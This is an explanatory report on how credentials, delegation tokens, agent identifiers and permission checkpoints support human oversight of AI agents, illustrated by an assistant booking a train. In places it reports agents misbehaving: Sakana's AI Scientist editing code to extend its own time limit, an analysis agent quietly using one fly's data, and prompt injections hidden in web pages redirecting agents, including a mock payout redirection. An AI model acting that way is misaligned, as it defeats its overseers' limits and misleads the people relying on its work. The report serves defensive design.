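# Provenance, credentials and permission systems in the human oversight of AI agents

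## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by calling tools and services, and that chooses the steps itself. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can send an email, change a file or buy a ticket. To do so, it acts on other people's systems with the accounts, data and money of its principal, the person or organisation it works for.

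Companies that run websites and databases have long had ways to identify who is making a request, limit what the requester may do, and record what it did. Developers are now adapting these mechanisms to AI agents. The mechanisms matter for oversight, which is a person's ability to set limits on an agent, notice what it does, intervene and correct it.

A small example shows most of what overseeing an agent involves. Ana asks an assistant to book her a train journey for under $400. She gives it read access to her calendar, so it can see her appointments but not change them, and lets it pay with the card saved in her booking-site account. Similar assistants are already on sale. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* lists Claude Duet from $20 a month and OpenAI Dots from $100.

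### Tool calls and discretion

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. A tool call is a short structured message in which the model names a tool and fills in the inputs. Ana's assistant would first call the calendar tool for her entries on the days in question. The software around the model runs that request and returns the entries as text. The model reads them, writes another call to search for trains, and gets a list of fares. It picks one and writes a purchase call with the train, the price and the stored card. When the confirmation comes back, it writes Ana a message and stops.

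The model never touches the calendar or the card directly. Each action passes through ordinary software, which can refuse the call, hold it until Ana agrees, or record it. Credentials and permissions mostly take effect at that point. Most calls would also do little lasting damage if they went wrong. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure is rough because Claude classified the calls. Buying a non-refundable ticket would count as irreversible.

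A conventional program runs steps written beforehand. A booking script for Ana would search, take the cheapest fare, pay and finish, and a programmer could read it first and know what it would do. If the cheap train had sold out, the script would fail or follow a branch that its programmer had foreseen. An agent would improvise, perhaps by booking two single tickets, a coach for the last leg, or a train a day earlier. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes this as handing over discretion as well as action, since the user leaves the agent to judge which procedure to follow. The paper calls the resulting room for error the goal-plan-execution gap. The model can misread the goal, plan badly for it, or stray from the plan while carrying it out. One of the paper's examples is the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Some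 experiments exceeded the time limit set by the team testing it, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have tried to make the experiments faster.

Employees have discretion too, but an AI agent differs from an employee in several ways. A colleague fills in details that an instruction leaves out, whereas one of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) kept having to tell coding agents which programming language to use, even where it seemed obvious. Another had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. A colleague can also usually explain why she did something, but Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasons is often incomplete or wrong. Finally, an agent has no job or reputation to lose, so an identifiable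 person or organisation has to be accountable for its actions, which means explaining them and bearing the consequences.

### Authentication, authorisation and audit

Computer security treats "who is asking?" and "what may they do?" as separate questions, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) applies the same separation to AI agents. Authentication confirms who is asking. Authorisation determines which actions that party may take and which resources it may use. For either check, the agent presents a credential, which is data that proves to a service who is asking or what they may do. Audit then establishes what the party did. South and colleagues use "auditability" slightly more narrowly, to mean that everyone involved can verify that the claims and credentials are unaltered, without which a record of events would be of little use.

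Ana can use each of these to find out something different. Suppose a charge from the booking site turns up on her card. Authentication lets her check whether the purchase was made by her assistant, by a thief, or by Ana herself, who then forgot. If the assistant signs in with her password, the site cannot distinguish it from Ana. She should check the assistant's authorisation before she starts, because it determines what the assistant could do while she isn't looking. If it can only read her calendar, for example, it can misread an appointment but cannot delete one. Audit lets her find out afterwards which trains the assistant looked at and what it bought.

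A $390 seat on the 5 a.m. train could pass all of these checks even though Ana would never have booked it.

Oversight also depends a good deal on where a limit is applied. Ana can type "under $400" into her request, as an instruction that the model will read and probably follow. Or the booking site can refuse any charge above $400, whatever the model does. South and colleagues discuss a very similar case, an agent that books a holiday, and favour the enforced limit. Putting the card number and the budget into the prompt makes security depend entirely on the model's reliability and on nobody tricking it.

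Popular advice tends to rely on typed instructions alone. Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight* offers readers a prompt for sorting their email that ends "Don't send anything without my approval." That instruction is sensible, but if the mail tool accepts send commands from the agent, only the model's compliance prevents it from sending an email without approval.

### Four forms of oversight

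Dhanorkar and colleagues group the oversight practices of the developers they interviewed into four forms: control in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the work, and review afterwards. The sample was small and skewed, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 already used agents regularly or heavily. The interviewer also asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the sequence partly reflects the questions, as the researchers point out. The four forms still work well as a checklist for assessing the technical mechanisms.

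Control in advance means instructing and limiting the agent before handing over the task. The developers kept files of base instructions in their projects, barred agents from certain code libraries, or listed things that an agent must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on this, while one used the default mode and had barely looked at the settings. Several felt that they had little control regardless. This seems to be partly because they relied mostly on prompts, which agents don't always follow. Authorisation supports this form of oversight most directly, because it sets a limit that holds whatever the model does. That limit is called scope, the set of actions and resources that a credential covers. In Ana's case, the scope is reading her calendar and spending up to $400 on her card.

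In joint planning, the person and the agent work out an approach before the agent starts. Developers drafted plans with the agent, broke big tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves to show what they wanted. The hard part was knowing how much detail to give, because the agent guesses wrong when it has too little, and providing too much can take as much work as doing the job alone.

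None of the access mechanisms can identify the journey Ana wants. Permissions limit what the assistant can reach, but there may be fifty journeys under $400. A short exchange about arrival times and connections might identify the right one. The plan can also change which permissions the assistant needs. If Ana and the assistant settle on going by train, the assistant doesn't need access to her airline account.

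Monitoring means watching the agent as it works and stepping in when something goes wrong. The developers rarely did this. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it ran, and they noticed problems from indirect signs, such as a run taking too long. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable. One developer found that he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers monitored so little because the tasks were short. When interviewed in July and August 2025, the developers mostly gave agents pieces of production work that took a minute or less.

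Many runs are still that short, but the long ones have become much longer. In Anthropic's data, the median stretch of work by Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the marketing firm Monks describes coding agents that run unwatched for 36 to 48 hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents now finish, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, though work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

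Hardly anyone will watch a 40-hour run, but a person can still intervene through an approval prompt, which holds one action until she allows or denies it, or through revocation, which withdraws a credential before it expires. If the assistant authenticates with its own credential, Ana can revoke it without locking herself out of the booking site. Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene well only if she first knows what the system can and cannot do, sees what it is doing, and has enough control to change its course. If a request to approve a $390 purchase doesn't mention the departure time, Ana can deny it, but she has no particular reason to.

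The developers talked most about overseeing the agent by reviewing its work afterwards. One read and approved every line the agent wrote. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Several judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

An audit record helps with this form of oversight because it lists the calls the agent actually made, regardless of what it had planned. Passi and Singh saw the value of such records at a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analysis. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. When the researchers went back over the steps, they found that the agent had used the track of only one fly, which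 happened to move at close to the average speed of the group.

Even when a record exists, people may not be able to use it. Passi and Singh also describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, and the log was 7,230 words long. Someone who had to check twenty such runs in a day would have to skip most of the text.

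In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "oversight" more narrowly, only for review after the fact and for policy and governance. They call what happens before or during the work "control", and the two together "supervision". The distinction is fair, since preventing a failure and finding out about it later are different jobs. For agents, though, the wider sense of oversight is more convenient, because one checkpoint on a tool call can refuse the call, send it to Ana for approval and log it.

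### Oversight without accountability, and accountability without oversight

A person or an agent can watch another agent closely without being accountable for the result. On a multi-day project at Monks, according to Digiday, several agents split the work and check one another's output against the original requirements. A checking agent can catch an error, but nobody can hold it accountable for one it misses. It can be just as hard to hold people accountable. If six employees of a travel company share one login to a dashboard from which any of them can stop any booking agent, the company has oversight, because they can see problems and stop them. But if a bad booking goes through, the log shows only the shared login. The company may owe the customer a refund, but nobody can say which employee was watching or why they let the booking through.

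Passi and Singh worry more about the reverse case, in which people stay formally accountable for results after losing sight of how the work gets done. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues contain traces of this. One developer worked with an agent that another team had set up, and he didn't think his own team had any say in which model it ran on. Another said that his colleagues make decisions in meetings by relying on him to know exactly how the code works, which is a problem if an agent wrote it and he isn't sure what every line does. Some clients of Monks seem to have anticipated this difficulty. They want a single registry where they can switch each agent on and off and track its spending.

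Ana could easily be in this position. The charge is on her card, but if the company behind the assistant keeps the only log, she cannot find out whether the assistant checked her calendar before it bought the ticket, or whether a better train was available at the same price. She would need that log to dispute the charge.

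## How does a service know which agent it is dealing with, and for whom it acts?

If the assistant signs in to the booking site with Ana's login, every line in the log will carry her name, and the log won't help her in a dispute. Security engineers call this impersonation. Under delegation, by contrast, the assistant has its own identity and acts with authority that Ana has granted.

### Impersonation and delegation

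Suppose Ana types her booking-site password into the assistant's settings. The assistant enters it on the login page, and the site opens a session for Ana. Every request, from the first search to the payment with her stored card, belongs to that session, so the site's log records a purchase by Ana. The assistant can also do anything else she can do there, such as look through her past journeys. It can spend $2,000, because the $400 limit exists only in her instructions to the assistant. To end the assistant's access, she has to change her password.

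*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says people commonly give agents access by handing over their personal and work passwords. It describes this as especially troublesome for transactions that a party must not be able to deny later, such as payments and the sharing of health records.

Under delegation, Ana keeps her password to herself. The assistant sends a token with each request, which is a short digital credential, usually signed and time-limited. Its fields might look like this:

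| Field | In Ana's token | What the booking site can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Ana's account number | Whose account and card the request concerns |
| Actor (`act`) | The assistant's identifier | Which agent is making the request |
| Audience (`aud`) | The booking site's address | That this site is the intended recipient |
| Scope (`scope`) | Search trains, buy tickets | Whether the grant covers this action |
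| Spending limit | $400 in total | Whether the price fits |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 6 p.m. today | Whether the token is still valid |

This is delegation because the token has a subject field for the user and an actor field for the agent. South (2025) argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that including both identities lets the site record who authorised a purchase and which agent made it. The foundation maintains OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

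Because of the audience field, Ana's calendar service would reject the token for the booking site, so the assistant needs a separate, read-only token for the calendar. A thief who stole one token would get into only one service.

The spending limit is harder because traditional scopes are fixed labels such as "buy tickets", with no room for an amount. The NIST specialists point to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that can describe a permission in more detail. The site still has to enforce the limit. If the $400 is a total, the site also has to add up earlier purchases, or the assistant could buy ten tickets at $390 each.

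A plain token works for anyone who holds it, and people leave tokens exposed in configuration files and logs. A short expiry limits the damage. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession adds further protection by requiring the assistant to prove with each request that it holds a secret key matching the token, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

### How Ana grants the authority

People usually grant such authority through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to her account at another service. In South and colleagues' example, a calendar service reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. OAuth's designers wanted such access to continue while the user is offline, which suits an agent. In Ana's case, it would work as follows.

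1. The company behind the assistant registers it with the booking site and receives a client ID, which is a public identifier for the program.
2. When Ana asks for a train, the assistant opens the booking site's own authorisation page in her browser. The link contains the client ID, the scope the assistant wants, and a scrambled version of a random secret that the assistant has just generated.
3. Ana signs in on that page, so her password goes only to the booking site.
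4. The page lists the access that the assistant wants, and Ana agrees or refuses.
5. If she agrees, the site sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
6. The assistant sends the code straight to the site together with the original secret. The site checks the secret against the scrambled version and returns a token.
7. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the site checks it before acting.

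Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 can't use it without the random secret. OAuth 2.1, the newer version, requires this protection.

An ordinary OAuth token may still have no actor field. The site often has only the client ID to identify the program, and that ID can be the same for every customer of the assistant. The ID also does not show that the program is an AI agent. South reports that services often log an agent's requests exactly as if the user had made them, and cites a proposed extension, "OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users", that would put the identities of both the user and the agent into the token.

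OAuth also assumes a single user. If Ana's department shared one assistant in a chat channel, its members might have different permissions, and it would be unclear whose name belongs in the subject field. South found no popular protocol for that case.

### A grant that Ana signs herself

South and colleagues would add proof of the agent's identity and a signed grant that ties the agent to the person. Their framework uses three tokens. Ana first signs in to an OpenID provider, which confirms people's identities to other services, and gets the same kind of user ID token that everyday logins already use. She then registers the assistant with the provider, or the company behind the assistant does so automatically. The resulting agent-ID token contains a unique identifier and, optionally, a description of what the assistant can and cannot do.

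Finally, Ana issues a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including a hash of each, a short code computed from the token's contents. It also sets the scope and the conditions under which it is valid, such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether Ana has revoked it. She can add a summary of the assistant's goal and an address for logs. The booking site checks her signature and confirms that the delegation token points to a valid user and a valid agent before granting access. If someone substituted a different agent, its ID token would produce a different hash and the check would fail.

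In ordinary OAuth, Ana clicks a button and a server issues the token. Here she signs the grant, and South and colleagues want her signature to prevent forgery and to show that she knowingly gave the assistant these powers. It should prevent forgery as long as nobody else has her signing key. Whether it shows that she knew what she was granting depends on the software around it. If the assistant's company keeps the key and signs whenever she taps "OK", the signature proves little more than that she tapped the button.

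The description of the agent's abilities could matter as much as the signature. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and opens every record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard note that it did not use all the available information. The doctor overlooks the note. If the agent's token had described it as text-only, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video. This would work only if the description was accurate and the portal acted on it.

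The framework generally depends on a central provider, which may be able to see which services Ana's assistant visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent carries and shows directly to a service. The agent can share just the part the service needs. For example, the assistant might prove that it acts for a verified adult without giving Ana's name. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew and revoke tokens, which developers would have to rebuild for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be the most practical.

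### Proving which program is running

A company also needs to check that a program identified as a certain agent really is that agent. One widely used way to do this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which gives each running program an identity document that other programs can verify. Companion software called SPIRE checks where and how the program is running, issues a short-lived document, and replaces it automatically, so the program doesn't have to store a permanent key.

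This works well inside one organisation. If the booking site ran its own refund agent, SPIRE could confirm that a request came from the refund program on an approved server, and the payment database could rely on that because the same company controls all three. But Ana's assistant runs on another company's servers, which the booking site cannot inspect. The two companies could agree beforehand to accept each other's identity documents, but an assistant that compares prices across the web will keep reaching sites that its maker has no agreement with.

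Even within a single organization, SPIFFE confirms which machine or container is running but not which model is inside it (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026, *Who is the 'I' in AI?*). Someone could therefore swap in a tampered model and keep the same identity. South proposes adding the agent's model, version and capabilities to the identity, so that services can adjust access to the risk.

### Anonymous clients in the Model Context Protocol

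The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI systems to tools and data. A tool provider runs an MCP server, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. The first version had no authentication. Its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, but OAuth starts with a company registering its program with a service beforehand, which is impractical when any client may want to connect to any server.

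MCP therefore relied on dynamic client registration. The client sends the server a description of itself, and the server immediately issues a client ID. South warns that if anyone can register, the server fills up with clients that have no link to a real developer, organisation or accountable party. An attacker can also overwhelm the server by registering huge numbers of clients. A fraudster could register a client under the name of a well-known assistant, and Ana might see the familiar name on the consent page and agree.

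In October 2025, South described one remedy: using a web address as the client ID. The developer publishes the client's details at that address, and the server fetches and checks them. This would make it harder for a fraudster who doesn't control the assistant company's website to impersonate the company. But the address identifies whoever runs the website, and South considers it insufficient to identify either the agent or the workload.

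### Identifying a single instance

Ana's assistant may have thousands of other users, all under one client ID. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that services should be able to identify each instance separately. An instance is roughly one chat session, with its user and its history. Instances of the same system can behave quite differently, because users give them different instructions and because an attacker may hijack one by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number distinguishes one Boeing 747 from others of the same design and links it to its own maintenance and incident history.

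The proposed ID would be an identifier for the system followed by one for the instance. It could include or link to the system's documentation, earlier incidents, and the IDs of any other instances the instance has created.

Chan and colleagues illustrate why existing credentials aren't enough with an agent that gathers recommendations for its user from search engines, shops and discussion forums, then malfunctions and starts to spam the forums and overload other services. Each service can revoke the agent's token and block its internet address, but the agent can still move on to new services. The services also have no common identifier to show that their complaints are about the same agent. With an instance ID, they could all report the same identifier to the company that runs the agent, which could investigate and shut it down.

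*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that an OAuth token is specific to one service and so cannot link an agent's activity across the parties it deals with. This limitation results partly from a useful protection. Separate tokens keep a theft at the booking site from exposing Ana's calendar, but they also make it harder to connect an agent's misconduct at one service with its misconduct at the other. The agent-ID token that South and colleagues propose could make that connection, provided that many services accepted tokens from the same provider or in the same format.

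The case for instance IDs has weak points, several of which the 2024 paper concedes. It is unclear how much harm the malfunctioning agent would do, the company might ignore the reports, and an attentive user could stop the agent first. In another scenario, where a user has agents make scam phone calls, the police could probably trace the internet addresses without IDs, so IDs might only save them time.

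An ID would also need protection against forgery. Encryption can stop an attacker from altering it in transit, and a digital signature shows who issued it. The hardest attack to deal with is attaching someone else's genuine ID to one's own agent. Preventing that requires a cryptographic link between the ID and the specific outputs of the agent instance. Without one, a service could accuse Ana of something that a stranger's agent did.

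It can even be hard to say when an instance ends. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it. But a user whose agent has a bad record could get a clean one by copying the conversation into a new session. People who run agents on their own computers, with no company to issue IDs, would need another way to get them.

Privacy is probably the more serious objection. An identifier that follows an assistant from site to site works much like a tracking cookie. If Ana kept the same assistant for years, its trail could reveal a lot about her, and advertisers or political campaigns could use it to try to influence her. The 2025 paper answers part of this by allowing an identifier to be linked to a person without revealing who that person is. A number plate can be traced to a driver but doesn't display the driver's name. Similarly, a trusted intermediary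 could hold Ana's identity and release it only under set conditions, such as for legal action. That would hide her name, but the trail would remain.

The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments for now. It would require IDs only for high-impact uses, such as large payments or contacting people, and would still let agents without an ID use services. Under that advice, an agent buying a $390 train ticket might well not need an ID.

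### Identifiers without a central issuer

This leaves open who should issue the identifiers. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar suits agents badly, because agents can be copied, modified and retired at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another. They propose decentralised identifiers (DIDs) instead. The agent or its owner generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private, and derives the identifier from the public one. Anyone can use the identifier to look up a document containing the public key. When Ana's assistant signs a message with the private key, the booking site can verify that the message comes from whoever controls that identifier.

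A DID can work across organisations, which SPIFFE does not readily do, and the assistant could present the same one at every service. But a DID shows the site only that the agent holds a certain key. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, so one fraudster could hold a thousand valid DIDs. Their full framework therefore adds checks on the model and its behaviour, and a cryptographic link to a responsible human, who still uses an existing login such as OAuth. So even without a central registrar for agents, the booking site needs someone it trusts to confirm Ana's identity.

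### Agents that use a browser

An assistant that operates a web browser can avoid these checks. OpenAI's Operator, for example, uses the same pages and buttons as a person. If Ana is logged in to the booking site, the agent's clicks arrive as part of her session, and the site has no reason to request a token. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's. The NIST specialists describe a similar problem when an agent runs on someone's computer under that person's user account, because each command the agent gives appears to come from the person.

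Websites already ask automated visitors to identify themselves by name, but the name is plain text that anyone can copy. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, can at best show that a visitor isn't human, but not which agent it is.

A proposal called Web Bot Auth uses signatures to identify the company that runs an agent. The company's software signs each web request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against the company's public key, whatever internet address the request comes from. Web infrastructure companies, including Cloudflare, Vercel and Browserbase, have worked together on the proposal. It is being considered by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

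If Ana's assistant signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, the booking site would know that the clicks in her session came from a particular company's agent. The site could record that or ask her to confirm a payment. It wouldn't know what Ana had authorised, because the signature identifies the platform and contains no grant from her. A dishonest operator can also leave the signature out, and the site then has to guess whether it is dealing with a person. Some sites may respond by refusing agents they cannot identify, which would limit what those agents can do on their own.

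### Where the standards stood in late 2026

Standards bodies were still working on most of these problems in late 2026. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until 2 April. They asked, among other things, what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last only as long as a task, and how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf. The standards under consideration included MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. The project would concentrate on agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would not at first cover a booking site that receives a request from Ana's assistant.

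The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's August post drew on them and reported that enterprises and vendors agree that agents need their own identifiers and credentials. It gave a less optimistic account of consumer use, where companies have little control over the agent and may struggle to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, a standards group for secure sign-in, is looking at ways to issue credentials to agents and bind them to their users, but that work is at an early stage. The specialists expect people to keep sharing passwords until the "secure path" is also the "easy path".

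On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. It followed on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles for both enterprise and consumer systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles would give each agent its own accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Because they include consumer systems, the principles cover cases like Ana's, but NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

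A summary of the comments is also available on the project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies must now write in place of "AI".) The centre is still collecting feedback. The programme for a conference session on 10 November described the demonstration as a planned project, and the practical guide it is meant to produce is further off.

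The OpenID Foundation, Cloudflare and the identity company Okta all answered a separate NIST request about agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists them among the filers who want agents to have unique, verifiable credentials that services can revoke at machine speed. The filers broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

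In the foundation's white paper, South says that existing standards work well for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation, but have serious gaps once it crosses into another. The foundation's working groups are developing common security requirements for enterprises and a standard way for a service to ask a separate policy system whether to allow a request. Meanwhile, vendors such as Microsoft and Okta have released agent identity systems that don't work well together. South worries that an agent might eventually need dozens of identities to do its job.

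Some governments want to assign the identities themselves. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities. It also cites a South China Morning Post report on China's first national standard for connecting agents. The standard has seven parts and includes a unified identity management framework for all AI agents. National schemes could give an agent an official identity at home, but a booking site abroad would still have to decide whether to recognise it.

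## What can a permission system stop, and what does it let through?

Once a service has identified which agent is calling and for whom, a permission system decides whether to carry out the call. It can stop Ana's assistant from spending $2,000 or deleting her appointments, whatever led the model to try. It is much less effective against mistakes within the assistant's permissions, such as buying a $390 ticket for the wrong train.

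### The checkpoint between the agent and its tools

Security engineers divide a permission system into two components. The enforcement point sits between the agent and its tools and intercepts every call. The decision point checks the call against a set of rules, called a policy, and returns a decision. The enforcement point then runs the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, presents a checkpoint called ScopeGate, which handles each call as follows.

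1. It looks up the tool in the policy and refuses any tool that isn't there.
2. It compares restricted values, such as the account that will receive a payment, with a list of approved ones.
3. If the call moves money, it checks that the amount is a proper number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If a repeat could do harm, it requires a key that stops the same payment from going through twice.
5. It allows the call only if every check succeeds, and it treats any error as a refusal.

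A call to pay the booking site $390 would pass, but a call to pay a stranger the same amount would fail at step 2. The checks don't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

A refusal does not have to end the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar checkpoint that by default sends the agent an error message with the reason, so that the agent can try something else. Developers can instead set the checkpoint to stop the run or ask the user.

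The checkpoint has to be outside the agent because hostile text can sway the model, which is also why a spending limit typed into a prompt is weak. In Mellafe Zuvic's payments example, such text can change the account in the agent's call, but it can't change the list of approved accounts.

The agent must also have no way around the checkpoint. If the assistant held the real token for Ana's account, it could contact the booking site directly. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the agent a stand-in token that works only at the checkpoint. When a call passes, the checkpoint attaches the real token and forwards the call to the service.

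A permission system also may not cover every tool. Shi and colleagues offer a version of Progent that users can install without changing the agent's code, but it misses any tools built into the agent. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) adds that the permission check must examine the operation that would actually run. A tool's description may explain why an agent would take an action, but it doesn't authorize the action.

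A strict checkpoint can be very effective. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites the Open Agent Passport, a system whose developers report that a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. They assume nobody has compromised the checkpoint itself. A policy can also reach zero by blocking a lot of useful work, so the figure means little without knowing how many legitimate tasks still succeeded.

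Many developers may be working without such a check. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checked by default whether the agent was allowed to use the values in a call. In a test with mock payments, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect a shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code ran the call, while ScopeGate blocked an identical one. Developers can add their own check, but only if they know it is missing.

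According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), some of the MCP servers that provide tools check nothing, and many authorise once and then store the result.

### Roles, attributes, scopes and sandboxes

Companies often base their rules on roles. An administrator defines a role such as "travel assistant", lists what it may do, and assigns it to a person or program. In the hierarchical version that inspired Zhu and colleagues, higher roles inherit the permissions of lower ones, so a "travel manager" could do everything a travel assistant can and also cancel other people's trips. With the lower role, Ana's assistant could search for and buy tickets but not cancel a colleague's trip. The role alone would not limit how much it could spend on a ticket.

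Attribute-based rules depend on the details of a request. One might allow a purchase if the price is under $400, the journey is on Thursday and the request arrives before 6 p.m., which is much closer to what Ana asked for. However, someone has to think of each condition, and the checkpoint needs trustworthy data to test it. A permission system can also do more than allow or refuse a request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* mentions a proposal to redact or summarise data for an agent. Ana's calendar could then show that she is busy until 4 p.m., but not that she is at the doctor's.

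OAuth scopes are permissions that the service defines, and it can be hard to pick the smallest one that suffices. Zhu and colleagues examined Google Calendar, which has 17 scopes for 37 operations, and found 24 operations that an agent could reach through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. Scope names can also be misleading. The scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it covers fewer operations.

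A task may have no single smallest scope that is enough for it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that in real scope catalogues, two scopes can each be enough for a task while neither contains the other. One scope might show the assistant everything in Ana's work calendar, and another only the busy hours in all her calendars. If either is enough to plan the journey, the better choice depends on what she would rather keep private.

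A sandbox works at a lower level, limiting which files, network addresses and stored secrets a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. This matters for MCP servers because many run on the user's computer with all the agent's privileges. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) has each server list the access it needs in a manifest, much as an Android app does, and runs the server in a sandbox that enforces the list. If Ana's calendar tool ran this way on her laptop, its manifest could list only the calendar service's address. A tampered version then couldn't read her documents or send her appointments somewhere else.

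To test whether manifests were practical, Bühler and colleagues collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and generated manifests from their source code. They sent 96 to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. Enforcement added only 0.6 milliseconds on average. But a sandbox cannot check whether an agent's actions over an allowed connection are the right ones. If the assistant may contact the booking site, it can buy the wrong ticket there. Security researchers call this the semantic gap, and Bühler and colleagues accept that access control cannot close it.

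### Permissions worked out from the task

These rules usually exist before Ana makes her request, so they tend to allow more than any one task needs. That conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills (packages that give agents extra abilities) and found that 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, had excess privileges.

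*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which least privilege should apply. For Ana's booking, they could work like this:

- **Tools:** the assistant cannot see the tool for cancelling journeys.
- **Steps:** it can pay only when the current step is a purchase.
- **Values:** the price cannot exceed $400.
- **Data:** the calendar returns only her busy hours.
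- **Helpers:** a second agent that compares fares has no power to pay.

Setting permissions by hand for every request would take longer than a task such as booking a train, so Progent and MiniScope derive the permissions from the task.

In Progent, a language model reads Ana's request and the list of tools, and drafts the rules before any outside text reaches it. The rules might allow train searches, calendar reads for Thursday and a purchase of up to $400, and the checkpoint blocks everything else.

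After a tool returns a result, the model can propose a revised policy. If the calendar shows that Ana's meeting is in Boston, the model might restrict purchases to trains going there. Suppose hidden text on a travel page then causes it to add permission to send email. An SMT solver, a separate program that tests logical conditions, checks whether each new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. An update that does, such as the email permission, needs approval, while other updates, such as the Boston restriction, take effect automatically.

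Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which hostile instructions are hidden in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent, while the agent's success on legitimate tasks stayed about the same. To imitate a careless user, the experiment automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions. The attack success rate was 2.5% with rules drafted from the initial request alone, and zero with human review. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

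The main experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to attack. Attacks on it succeeded 6.8% of the time without protection and 0.5% with Progent. On another benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart.

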